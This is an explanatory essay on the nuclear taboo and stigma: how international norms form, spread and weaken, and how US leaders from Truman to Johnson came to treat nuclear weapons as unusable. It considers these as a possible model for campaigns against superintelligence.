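# The nuclear taboo and stigma as a strategy against catastrophic technology

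## What are the nuclear taboo and stigma?

On 6 and 9 August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Scholars call one proposed reason for this the nuclear taboo, a belief, common to governments and publics in much of the world, that using such a weapon first would be wrong. In sociology, a stigma is a mark that discredits whoever bears it. Campaigners have tried to stigmatize nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Since about 2010 some of them, together with many governments that have no nuclear weapons, have also tried to stigmatize the states that do.

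Few people expected the record of non-use to last. The Hiroshima bomb killed 80,000 people when it exploded, and the toll had reached 145,000 by the end of 1945, according to the Peruvian diplomat Manuel Rodríguez Cuadros in *El poder nuclear y la correlación de fuerzas en el mundo actual* (2026). Weapons that work are usually used again. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes his forecast in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) and notes that the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 warheads at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners* (2026), puts the present total at about 12,100, held by nine states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan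 and North Korea. The journal article *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) recounts that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy an escalation plan whose last phase was general nuclear war.

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, the fear that the victim or its ally would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this as part of the story, but points out that it does not explain cases such as Vietnam or the Falklands, where a nuclear-armed state fought an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. She argues that the overall pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo. This is a more modest claim than critics sometimes assume, since she allows for luck and does not say that the taboo explains most of the record.

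If she is right, a moral belief has held up where there are few legal limits. Amy Woolf notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026) that Russia and the United States have had no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces since 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty to cap them, expired. That makes the nuclear case attractive to people who fear other technologies, including opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They face companies with strong reasons to build it and governments that may refuse any formal limit, so it matters to them whether stigma can work without law.

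### Norm, taboo and tradition

A norm is a shared standard of right or wrong conduct for a given kind of actor. It can apply to soldiers but not civilians, or to most states but not a privileged few. Tannenwald has also used a looser definition, "shared expectations about behavior", for instance in the lecture slides *The Great Unraveling* (Tannenwald 2020). That definition includes behavior that people expect but few would call a standard of right conduct, such as governments spying on one another.

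A taboo is an especially forceful norm that guards people against something they regard as dangerous. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. A weapon could therefore go unused for a century without any taboo, if nobody had occasion to use it. A taboo could also survive a violation, just as the belief that murder is wrong survives murders.

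To judge whether the prohibition on using nuclear weapons is a taboo rather than an ordinary norm, Tannenwald looks for certain objective features of a taboo and finds most of them. It is a prohibition, it concerns a danger, and people expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also draws a bright line between non-use and use. Exploding a small warhead in an empty desert would cross that line as surely as exploding a large one over a city, and either would immediately create a fundamentally different situation. Most rules of war lack such a line. For example, lawyers can argue for years about whether an air raid did excessive harm to civilians, because that is a matter of degree.

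By her own account, the nuclear case falls short of a full taboo in two ways. First, many taboos in modern societies have the force of law, but when she wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons, as one did for chemical weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court had found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide the case of a state whose survival was at stake. The second shortfall is larger. Some taboos forbid the object itself, but nuclear-armed states build the weapon, train crews to launch it and plan for its use without violating the nuclear taboo.

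The legal gap has since narrowed a little. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, which outlaws using nuclear weapons and many other activities involving them. It has been in force since January 2021, but it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Tannenwald's reply to both shortfalls is that a taboo exists partly because people believe it does. American officials were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use. She quotes the sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, the article that preceded the book, observes that some of the officials who spoke of a taboo resented it and wanted to be rid of it, so they had little reason to invent it. That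 seems a good answer to sceptics who would dismiss such talk as empty rhetoric. It is less helpful for establishing what the officials themselves believed, since those who wanted to be rid of the taboo did not share it.

She deals with this by distinguishing two ways a taboo can work. It can work instrumentally, when a leader sees nothing wrong in the act but holds back because he knows that allies, voters or his own staff would be appalled. In her reading, President Nixon was probably in this position during the Vietnam War. A taboo can also work substantively, when the leader thinks the act is wrong in itself and so doesn't weigh the consequences.

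Some writers prefer the weaker term "tradition of non-use", meaning a custom that leaders have kept since 1945 largely out of prudence and concern for their reputation. They do not want to set a precedent that an enemy might follow, or to be remembered as the one who broke the custom. If using nuclear weapons no longer carried these risks, a leader who held the taboo would still have a reason not to use them, but one who respected only the tradition would not. Tannenwald herself sometimes uses "tradition" and "norm" almost interchangeably, which can make the literature confusing.

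The war with Iran, which began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, shows how little non-use alone can establish about the taboo. President Trump said in October that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to a Reuters report published by Al-Monitor as *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). In August he had called the idea "a stupid question" because the Iranians were already "totally defeated militarily", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. His scorn may reflect some trace of the taboo, but the reason he gave was a lack of military need, which a leader with no moral objection could also have given.

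Sources also disagree somewhat about what the taboo forbids. Tannenwald takes it to forbid first use but not retaliation. Woolf describes a norm that grew from the idea of reserving nuclear weapons for "only the most extreme circumstances", which seems to allow a desperate state to use them first. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, likewise makes an exception for a state whose existence is in immediate danger. It also argues that nuclear threats, such as President Putin's over Ukraine, weaken the taboo without breaking it. A prohibition that leaves room for threats and makes an exception for survival is still a strong norm, but it is harder to describe as unthinking.

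### Three effects of a norm

Norms do more than stop people from doing things. Tannenwald distinguishes three effects, and the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, illustrates all three. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

A norm has a regulative effect when it restrains conduct that would be possible whether or not the norm existed. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked American troops with chemical weapons. Tannenwald admits that the Gulf War is an imperfect test of the taboo, because the coalition was never in enough trouble to make using nuclear weapons tempting.

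A norm has a constitutive effect when it helps create the categories people think with, or their idea of who they are. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" marks one class of arms as illegitimate and leaves the rest as "conventional", that is, ordinary and usable. The norm also shaped identity. When someone asked John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, about using small nuclear weapons against Iraq, he reportedly answered, "we just don't do things like that." His answer expressed an idea of what kind of country the United States is, rather than a calculation of consequences.

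The nuclear taboo also has permissive effects, meaning that destruction by other means attracts less blame because attention is on nuclear weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. They also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly led to a great many civilian deaths. Officials remarked that they could do equivalent damage without the moral problems of using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's evidence shows that officials reasoned this way, but not that they would have bombed less without the taboo, since air forces wrecked cities well before 1945. Still, anyone who hopes to stigmatize a technology has reason to worry that the stigma will make other destructive technologies more acceptable.

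### Stigma and who can impose it

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his 1963 book *Stigma*, defined the term as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) draws two conditions for stigma from Goffman's work. First, a society must classify the attribute as deviant, since no attribute is shameful by nature. Second, the bearer must share the society's beliefs about what one ought to be. Someone who rejects those beliefs may suffer from other people's contempt but will not feel disgraced.

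Stigmatization, the process of attaching a stigma, has four components in the account that Sauer and Reveraert take from two other sociologists, Bruce Link and Jo Phelan:

- **Labelling.** People pick out one difference among many and give it a name.
- **Stereotyping.** They tie the label to a crude and usually bad character.
- **Separation.** They divide "us" from "them".
- **Status loss.** Those on the wrong side lose standing, and with it material goods such as jobs and housing.

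Link and Phelan add that all this must happen in a situation of power. Many groups dislike other groups, but only powerful ones can make their dislike have serious consequences. Their examples include the treatment of the Irish in the nineteenth-century United States and of Jews in Nazi Germany.

The condition that stigmatizers be more powerful than those they stigmatize is a problem for anti-nuclear campaigners. The condition is met for North Korea, because the states that condemn it include all the strongest. But when most of the world's governments try to shame the United States, Russia or France, the weak are trying to label the strong. Goffman's requirement of shared belief may not be met either, since nuclear-armed governments tend to regard their arsenals as a source of prestige. Boris Johnson, while mayor of London, warned that without its Trident nuclear missiles Britain would become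 "a kind of military capon", or castrated cockerel. Sauer and Reveraert reply that this objection relies on too narrow a notion of power. They argue that having more states on one's side is also a form of power, and that the bomb confers status only because people treat it as though it does. The second point is surely correct, but that does not mean people will easily stop treating it that way.

Sociologists write about stigmatized people, but most writers on nuclear arms talk of stigmatizing the weapon. Defenders of nuclear weapons prefer this usage, according to Sauer and Reveraert, who consider it a confusion. They argue that the purpose is to change how states behave, so the stigma has to attach to the state. Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, made a similar argument when she wrote that stigma can make a weapon "incompatible with the identity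 a state wishes to hold in the world". This argument seems right about possession but goes too far about use, because by 1991 American officials had come to see nuclear weapons as unfit for use without feeling any shame at owning thousands of them.

### Use, possession and development

A campaign can therefore try to make it shameful to use a technology, to possess it, or to develop it, and success with one does not by itself achieve the others. Tannenwald's taboo covers use. As she wrote in 1999, American leaders came to believe that nuclear weapons should not really be used, but "they were not willing to give up nuclear deterrence." The ban treaty covers development, production, testing, possession, use and the threat of use.

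The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already covered possession. It allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to hold nuclear weapons for the time being, and in return they must pursue disarmament. Every other party promises not to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

Scholars read this bargain in opposite ways. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2010 interview in SGI Quarterly, Tannenwald held that the NPT contains a norm of non-possession for everyone, because the five have a legal duty to negotiate towards full disarmament. Sauer and Reveraert argue that the treaty gives the five a privilege, and they note that the same five hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. Both readings have support in the text. But the duty to disarm has no deadline, and a government that owns nuclear weapons under the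 treaty can describe itself as a member in good standing, which makes it difficult to shame for owning them.

Development is the least settled target of the taboo and stigma. It happens in laboratories and at test sites, often in secret, and before the weapon has harmed an enemy. Still, in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as alarm grew about radioactive fallout, which researchers were measuring in children's teeth. The agreement allowed underground tests and, as Woolf notes, did little to slow the growth of the arsenals.

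## How does an international norm form and spread?

The nuclear taboo did not exist in August 1945, so people must have created and spread it since. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is the best-known general account of how norms form and spread. Both are constructivists, political scientists who think that shared ideas shape what states want as well as how they pursue it. This view is now mainstream. Finnemore notes in *When Old Constructivism Was New* that by 2024 constructivists had written seven of the eleven most cited articles in *International Organization*, the journal that published the 1998 article.

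Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm may not get through all three, and they expect many to fail before the cascade.

Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others ought to behave. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain these entrepreneurs' motives without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. But entrepreneurs also calculate, and some are very good at working out how to change what other people want. They rely on persuasion, and sometimes they must first persuade the people they mean to help. Early suffragists, for instance, had to convince most women that voting was in their interest.

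In the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm join international organizations and campaign networks in pressing other governments to adopt it. They praise those that conform and criticize those that don't, sometimes backing their words with aid or sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization. A government may yield because it wants legitimacy, since its citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it. It may also want to show that it belongs, or its leaders may want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. These motives all depend on the government caring what its critics think, which is close to Goffman's condition for stigma.

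In the internalization stage, people follow a norm out of habit and rarely debate it. Few people now discuss whether women should be allowed to vote, for example, and governments don't reconsider the question at each election. Professions play a large part in internalization because training teaches values along with skills. Medical schools teach doctors to put life first, and a health ministry that hires doctors acquires that value with them.

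### The tipping point

A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink propose two conditions for reaching it. First, norms rarely tip before about one-third of all states have adopted them, though reaching that share does not guarantee that the rest will follow. Second, the adopters must include some critical states, though not necessarily all of them. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, or if the state's moral standing leads others to follow, as South Africa's did under Nelson Mandela. The nuclear-armed states matter most to the purpose of the nuclear ban treaty, and none of them has joined.

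The main evidence for the one-third figure is women's suffrage. The American campaign began with the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and by 1930 only twenty countries, about a third of those that existed, had given women the vote. All twenty acted under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About 48 more countries followed over the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure. The other case is the campaign against landmines, where about 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997 and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December.

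Two successful campaigns are weak evidence for a general threshold. Scholars dated the tipping point for suffrage to 1930 by looking back at when adoption sped up, so the one-third figure describes that case but does not test whether a general threshold exists. Some of the later adoptions also resulted from the Second World War, as France, Italy and Japan rebuilt their political systems. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for such shocks. They also acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict tipping, and they offer both conditions as tentative hypotheses, so one-third is best treated as a rule of thumb.

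### The Red Cross

In 1859 Henri Dunant, a Genevan businessman, came upon the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in northern Italy and spent several days organizing local people to care for the wounded. His book *A Memory of Solferino* (1862) proposed a neutral organization to help wounded soldiers, "almost as an afterthought" according to the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat. In 1863 he and four other Genevans founded the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). One of the four was Guillaume Henri Dufour, a celebrated Swiss general, whose reputation must have helped with army officers.

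The committee had to overcome an older norm, under which commanders treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. It had to persuade them that they could protect the wounded without giving up their war aims. In 1864, only five years after the battle, twelve European states adopted the first Geneva Convention.

Finnemore and Sikkink regard France and Britain as the critical states in the cascade that followed, which brought in nearly all of Europe. After securing its treaty, the ICRC helped governments teach the rules to their soldiers, and it collected and published reports of violations to put pressure on the violators. Why governments agreed to any of this is disputed. Every army has wounded men, so governments had a self-interested reason to agree, but *Rules of War and Wars of Rules*, a study of how the ICRC won states over, finds such explanations insufficient. It puts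 more weight on the culture of the time, in which war was already an institution with rules that were changing.

By the Second World War, some soldiers trusted the norm against shooting medics enough to risk their lives on it. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow describes an American medic by the river Roer who put on his Red Cross bib, stood in the open to make sure the Germans saw him, and then walked out to bandage a wounded man. Morrow's explanation is strategic, although the episode looks like internalization. He argues that the law of war works by letting each side know what to expect from the other. On that view, the Germans may have held their fire because they wanted American troops to spare German medics.

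As with nuclear weapons, the moral and strategic explanations predict different behavior only when the enemy cannot or will not reciprocate. Oxfam's *What restrains extreme violence* argues for internalization: law sets the standard, but restraint lasts longer when fighters have absorbed the values behind it.

### What norm entrepreneurs do

Much of a norm entrepreneur's work is framing, which means describing a practice in terms that lead people to see it as wrong. Campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", because many societies approve of male circumcision. They did much better once they called it mutilation and campaigned against "violence against women". The new words also tied their claim to human rights norms that many governments had already accepted. The political scientist Richard Price thinks the prohibition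 on chemical weapons benefited in the same way from an older prohibition on poison.

Some claims seem to spread more easily than others. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Sikkink and Margaret Keck argue that campaigns cross cultures best when they concern legal equality, or bodily harm to innocent people with a short chain from cause to victim. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people ran, did not. Price doubts that a norm's content explains so much, pointing out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has prohibited.

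Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. Some start their own, as Dunant did. Others work inside an existing body, such as the World Bank, and have to cope with its habits. Economists there resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the benefits. The World Bank has leverage over poor countries, but campaign networks can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them.

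*From Transnational to Transcalar*, published by E-International Relations, describes Keck and Sikkink's "boomerang" pattern, in which local activists blocked by their own government appeal to international non-governmental organizations (NGOs). The NGOs then rally foreign governments or international institutions to press that government. This works only if somebody abroad has influence over that government, and such influence is easier to gain over a small state than over the United States or China.

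*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" boomerang, in which international NGOs blocked at the international level start a campaign themselves and then bring in local activists. The ordinary boomerang gives local people some control over what others say on their behalf, whereas campaigners who start from abroad find it harder to show whom they represent.

### Campaigns that never start, and campaigns on the other side

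Most of the evidence for the life cycle comes from norms that succeeded. Someone who studies only these will find determined entrepreneurs and good frames in every case, but won't learn how many failed campaigns had them too. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, studied both weapons that campaigners had fought and weapons they had left alone. She found that since the early 1990s, at least as many comparable weapons had escaped campaigners' attention as had been banned.

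Carpenter traces much of the difference to gatekeepers, a few well-connected organizations whose decision to take up an issue can matter more than the efforts of the people who first raise it. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* gives the example of autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Activists had been raising concern about them since 2004, but most other campaigners had ignored their calls for a ban. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and by April 2013 a group of NGOs was launching a campaign outside Parliament in London. Later research by Carpenter and her colleagues found that gatekeepers' relations with other organizations affect how they see both an issue and the people promoting it, so a cause can languish for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

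Norms also have organized opponents, including governments that promote norms of their own. *Not completely the new normal* describes how, after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the United States promoted a norm that would have made targeted killing acceptable, and Human Rights Watch tried to stop it from taking hold. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a new norm has to compete with others, but they say less about what happens when its opponents also have norm entrepreneurs and platforms, and far more power.

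Great-power opposition does not necessarily stop a norm from spreading. Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, argues that both gained support partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed them. In her account, NGOs and a few leading states engineered the cascades, which began earlier than the standard model predicts. But other states could conclude and observe these treaties without the great powers, and it is less clear that great-power opposition would help a norm whose purpose was to restrain the great powers.

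### Norms that weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle model has no stage in which a norm dies. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, observes that constructivists had paid much less attention to how norms collapse than to how they arise, and suggests that they preferred to study "nice" norms. It credits Ryder McKeown with extending the model to include "norm regress".

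McKeown's *Norm regress* examines how the norm against torture weakened. Few norms looked more secure, since the treaties against torture allow no exceptions. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in the Bush administration defined torture so narrowly that they could call the CIA's harsh interrogations lawful. McKeown calls these officials norm revisionists and concludes that the United States, the norm's most important proponent, had greatly weakened what had been a very strong norm. American public opinion also moved towards accepting torture. President Obama banned the interrogation methods in 2009, but Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to bring back waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning.

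Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that this kind of diagnosis is usually premature. They say that a norm is part of a wider structure of norms and rules that helps it withstand a challenge, and that compliance is a poor measure of its strength. They are surely right about compliance, since governments tortured people in secret long before 2001 and few observers concluded that the norm against torture was dead. Their argument is less reassuring about the United States, where officials not only broke the rule but also argued for a different one.

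A violation can clarify a norm. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* examines how courts, commissions of inquiry and expert committees respond when a state breaks the prohibition on torture. To rule on the case, they must decide exactly what the norm forbids, and their decisions influence later law. How much a violation damages a norm therefore depends a good deal on how others respond.

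### How to tell which stage a norm has reached

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink study the discussion that norms prompt, especially the justifications people give for breaking them. They treat whether states comply as a separate question.

While a norm is emerging, most governments that ignore it feel no need to explain themselves, and those that adopt it do so because of campaigns at home. A cascade has probably begun when governments adopt the norm without a domestic campaign and the holdouts start to make excuses. When the United States gave reasons for continuing to use landmines in South Korea, for example, it was acknowledging a norm it had not accepted.

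Internalization is harder to detect because its main sign is silence, and people are also silent about things that nobody has thought of doing. The test is how people respond when somebody suggests breaking the norm. John Sununu's Gulf War answer, "we just don't do things like that", is what one would expect if the norm had been internalized. Violators of an internalized norm also tend to hide or deny what they have done. An army that has bombed a hospital will usually call it a mistake or claim that enemy fighters were using the building, and both excuses imply that hospitals are normally off limits.

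A norm is weakening when violators stop making excuses and defend the forbidden act itself, particularly if other governments do not object. By that test, the norm against torture was at greater risk in the United States in 2016, when a presidential candidate openly promised waterboarding, than in 2002, when government lawyers wrote secret memos arguing that waterboarding was not torture.

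## How did nuclear weapons come to be seen as unusable?

The American government was unapologetic about using nuclear weapons in August 1945. President Truman at first justified the bombings as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities, and he threatened "a rain of ruin from the air" if Japan fought on. He did not offer what became the standard justification, that the bombs had saved American lives, until October. Tannenwald cites a survey from shortly after the war in which about 86 percent of Americans approved of the bombings. Early protests came only from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

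### Two precedents

The war left two precedents for thinking about the new weapon. One was strategic bombing. On 10 March 1945 American planes set fire to Tokyo and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, at least as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately. The air force saw the atomic bomb as another weapon for the same job, and its early plans were to drop it on enemy cities.

The other precedent was poison gas. Armies had used it in the First World War, but American and European armies did not use it against each other in the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists drew on this example in the Franck report, which proposed alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan. They suggested the atomic bomb might also become unusable because "public opinion would disapprove."

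When news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, played down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they feared people would compare radiation to poison gas, which President Roosevelt had called "terrible and inhumane." In 1946 Harvey Bundy, an aide to the former Secretary of War, wrote that the bomb was meant to explode high enough to avoid any charge of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this, since officials gave radiation little thought before Hiroshima. If he is right, Bundy's claim is better evidence of what worried officials in 1946 than of what they had planned in 1945.

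### A category of its own

Truman did much to set the bomb apart from ordinary weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he refused to give the military custody of the bombs. According to the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material, and the armed forces could receive weapons only when the president directed it. Truman defended the arrangement by saying that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He said the government had to treat it differently from "rifles and cannon".

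Truman began an immense nuclear buildup and made the bomb the centerpiece of American defense strategy. But his decision to keep the bomb in civilian custody left behind the idea that the president should decide whether to use it, and on more than military grounds.

In January 1946, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The phrase came from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war and later wrote that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons. In August 1948, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable effect. This definition officially grouped the atomic bomb with poison gas, a comparison that Groves and the War Department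 seem to have feared.

Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while building its own. American leaders saw this largely as propaganda, and most Western governments rejected any ban that did not come with verified disarmament. But they did not want to seem opposed to disarmament, so they kept attending talks whose stated purpose was to get rid of the weapons they relied on. In Tannenwald's view, this cynical diplomacy on both sides helped spread the idea that nuclear weapons were illegitimate.

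### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, during the Korean War. In February his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that they should break down the "false distinction" between the atomic bomb and other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling quotes the remark, from a history by McGeorge Bundy, in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). He points out that Dulles must have thought the restraint on using the bomb was real even if the distinction was false.

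According to National Security Council minutes from March 1953, Deane Malott, a civilian consultant, said the United States ought to use a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps it should, but that the effect on allies would be very serious, since they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being.

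The Eisenhower administration tried to have small nuclear weapons treated as ordinary munitions, a policy that became known as conventionalization. These "tactical" weapons, meant for the battlefield, were becoming more plentiful and seemed a cheaper way to resist a Soviet attack than large armies. At a National Security Council meeting on 7 October 1953, members argued at length about the budget, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson asked whether the government intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. Eisenhower told the military chiefs to count on using them in a general war but not in "minor affairs". He also warned that nothing would upset the world so much as announcing a decision to use them. Dulles repeated that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo".

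On 29 October the National Security Council adopted a new basic policy, NSC 162/2, under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions" in the event of hostilities. Officials soon disagreed about what this meant. In his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953), Walter Bedell Smith told Eisenhower that the State Department took the sentence as permission for the military to plan on having the weapons. He did not think it settled whether to use them in any particular war, which would depend on allies and the risk of a wider conflict. But Smith accepted that the Defense Department should take custody of much of the stockpile, which would largely undo Truman's arrangement. Schelling considers the policy's sentence on nuclear weapons "more rhetorical than factual", because declaring a taboo over does not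 end it.

Between 1953 and 1960, all the US military services built nuclear weapons into their doctrine. In December 1954, NATO authorized its commanders to plan on using tactical nuclear weapons promptly against a Soviet attack, even if the Soviets had not used any. The United States also shipped large numbers of these weapons to Europe.

Eisenhower and Dulles also tried to change how people thought about nuclear weapons. Dulles told reporters in December 1954 that atomic weapons merely had "greater destructive capacities" than earlier ones, and he compared them with the Allied bombing of German cities. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling remarks that the same argument would have justified using gas, but as far as anyone knows, Eisenhower never proposed that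 when he commanded the Allied armies in Europe.

In 1954 American officials discussed dropping atomic bombs to save a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. According to Schelling, Bundy suggests that Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted to weaken the taboo by setting a precedent that would make such bombs "internationally acceptable".

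### Why the campaign failed

By 1957 Dulles himself was arguing for restraint. According to National Security Council minutes of 27 May 1957, the council discussed a new policy, drafted to reflect the Defense Department's views, under which US forces would use nuclear weapons selectively in local wars. Dulles said he accepted more fully than any of his State Department colleagues that nuclear weapons would inevitably be treated as conventional, but he thought it was too early to treat them that way.

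Dulles doubted that the United States had any nuclear weapon suited to a limited war, since its "little bang" weapons were of the type used on Hiroshima. Admiral Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, interrupted to say that the United States was now developing weapons 5 or 10 percent the size of the Nagasaki bomb. Dulles had not known this, and he said the allies certainly did not either. So he had spent four years arguing for the ordinary use of tactical nuclear weapons without knowing whether the country had any that could spare the surrounding area. Five months later he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that using nuclear weapons "need not involve vast destruction".

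Dulles's other objection was that people abroad thought using nuclear weapons was wrong. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, believed this out of deep religious feeling. Dulles also recalled that German delegates at a 1907 peace conference in The Hague had argued that it was impractical to make exceptions for particular weapons. He said they were perhaps right but had made a very bad impression. He warned that if the United States used nuclear weapons in local conflicts, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". All his assistant secretaries opposed the new policy because of its effect on opinion in their regions.

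The council still adopted the statement that nuclear weapons were conventional "from a military point of view". The draft had said that allies "must accept" them as an integral part of the arsenal, but the final text said that the United States should keep trying to persuade the allies to do so. In effect, the council admitted that four years of persuasion had not been enough. In the United States, too, polls had begun in the mid-1950s to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

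In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the course they had been following. That August, when advisers reported enthusiastically on recent weapons tests, he replied that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful but not as powerful as world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year under pressure from protesters alarmed by fallout.

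Tannenwald concludes that the effort to have nuclear weapons treated as conventional ones had clearly failed by the end of the 1950s. Eisenhower and Dulles accepted only that using them in a local war would do too much political damage for now. Neither had come to share the taboo, and Dulles still expected opinion to change once the allies understood what small nuclear weapons could do.

It is also unclear how much of the opinion that discouraged nuclear use was moral. Adenauer's objection was moral, but the allies Eisenhower mentioned in 1953 feared being bombed. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers contributed to the taboo only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged. That may be true of the superpowers' own fears, but fear of a Soviet response had already helped make nuclear weapons unpopular in Europe.

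### After the Cuban missile crisis

When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, his officials still disagreed about whether to keep calling nuclear weapons conventional. The Kennedy administration largely settled the matter. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, pressed NATO to build up its conventional forces and depend less on nuclear ones. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Schelling is sure that the crisis added to the revulsion that Kennedy and some of his advisers felt towards nuclear weapons.

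McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's strategy still depended on threatening to do so. They blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and introduced electronic locks to prevent unauthorized launches. Rusk later wrote that if the United States had ever used the bomb, Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

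In September 1964 President Johnson publicly rejected the policy of the 1950s. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, and after "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, to use one now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling was struck by the reference to 19 years. He thought Johnson was treating the record of non-use as an investment that the nuclear powers had built up and that a single explosion could destroy.

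Soviet leaders seem to have reached a similar view without admitting it. Throughout the 1960s they officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent great sums on the ability to drop conventional bombs from aircraft, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling calls both sides' spending on conventional forces a form of arms control, "even if inexplicit, even if denied".

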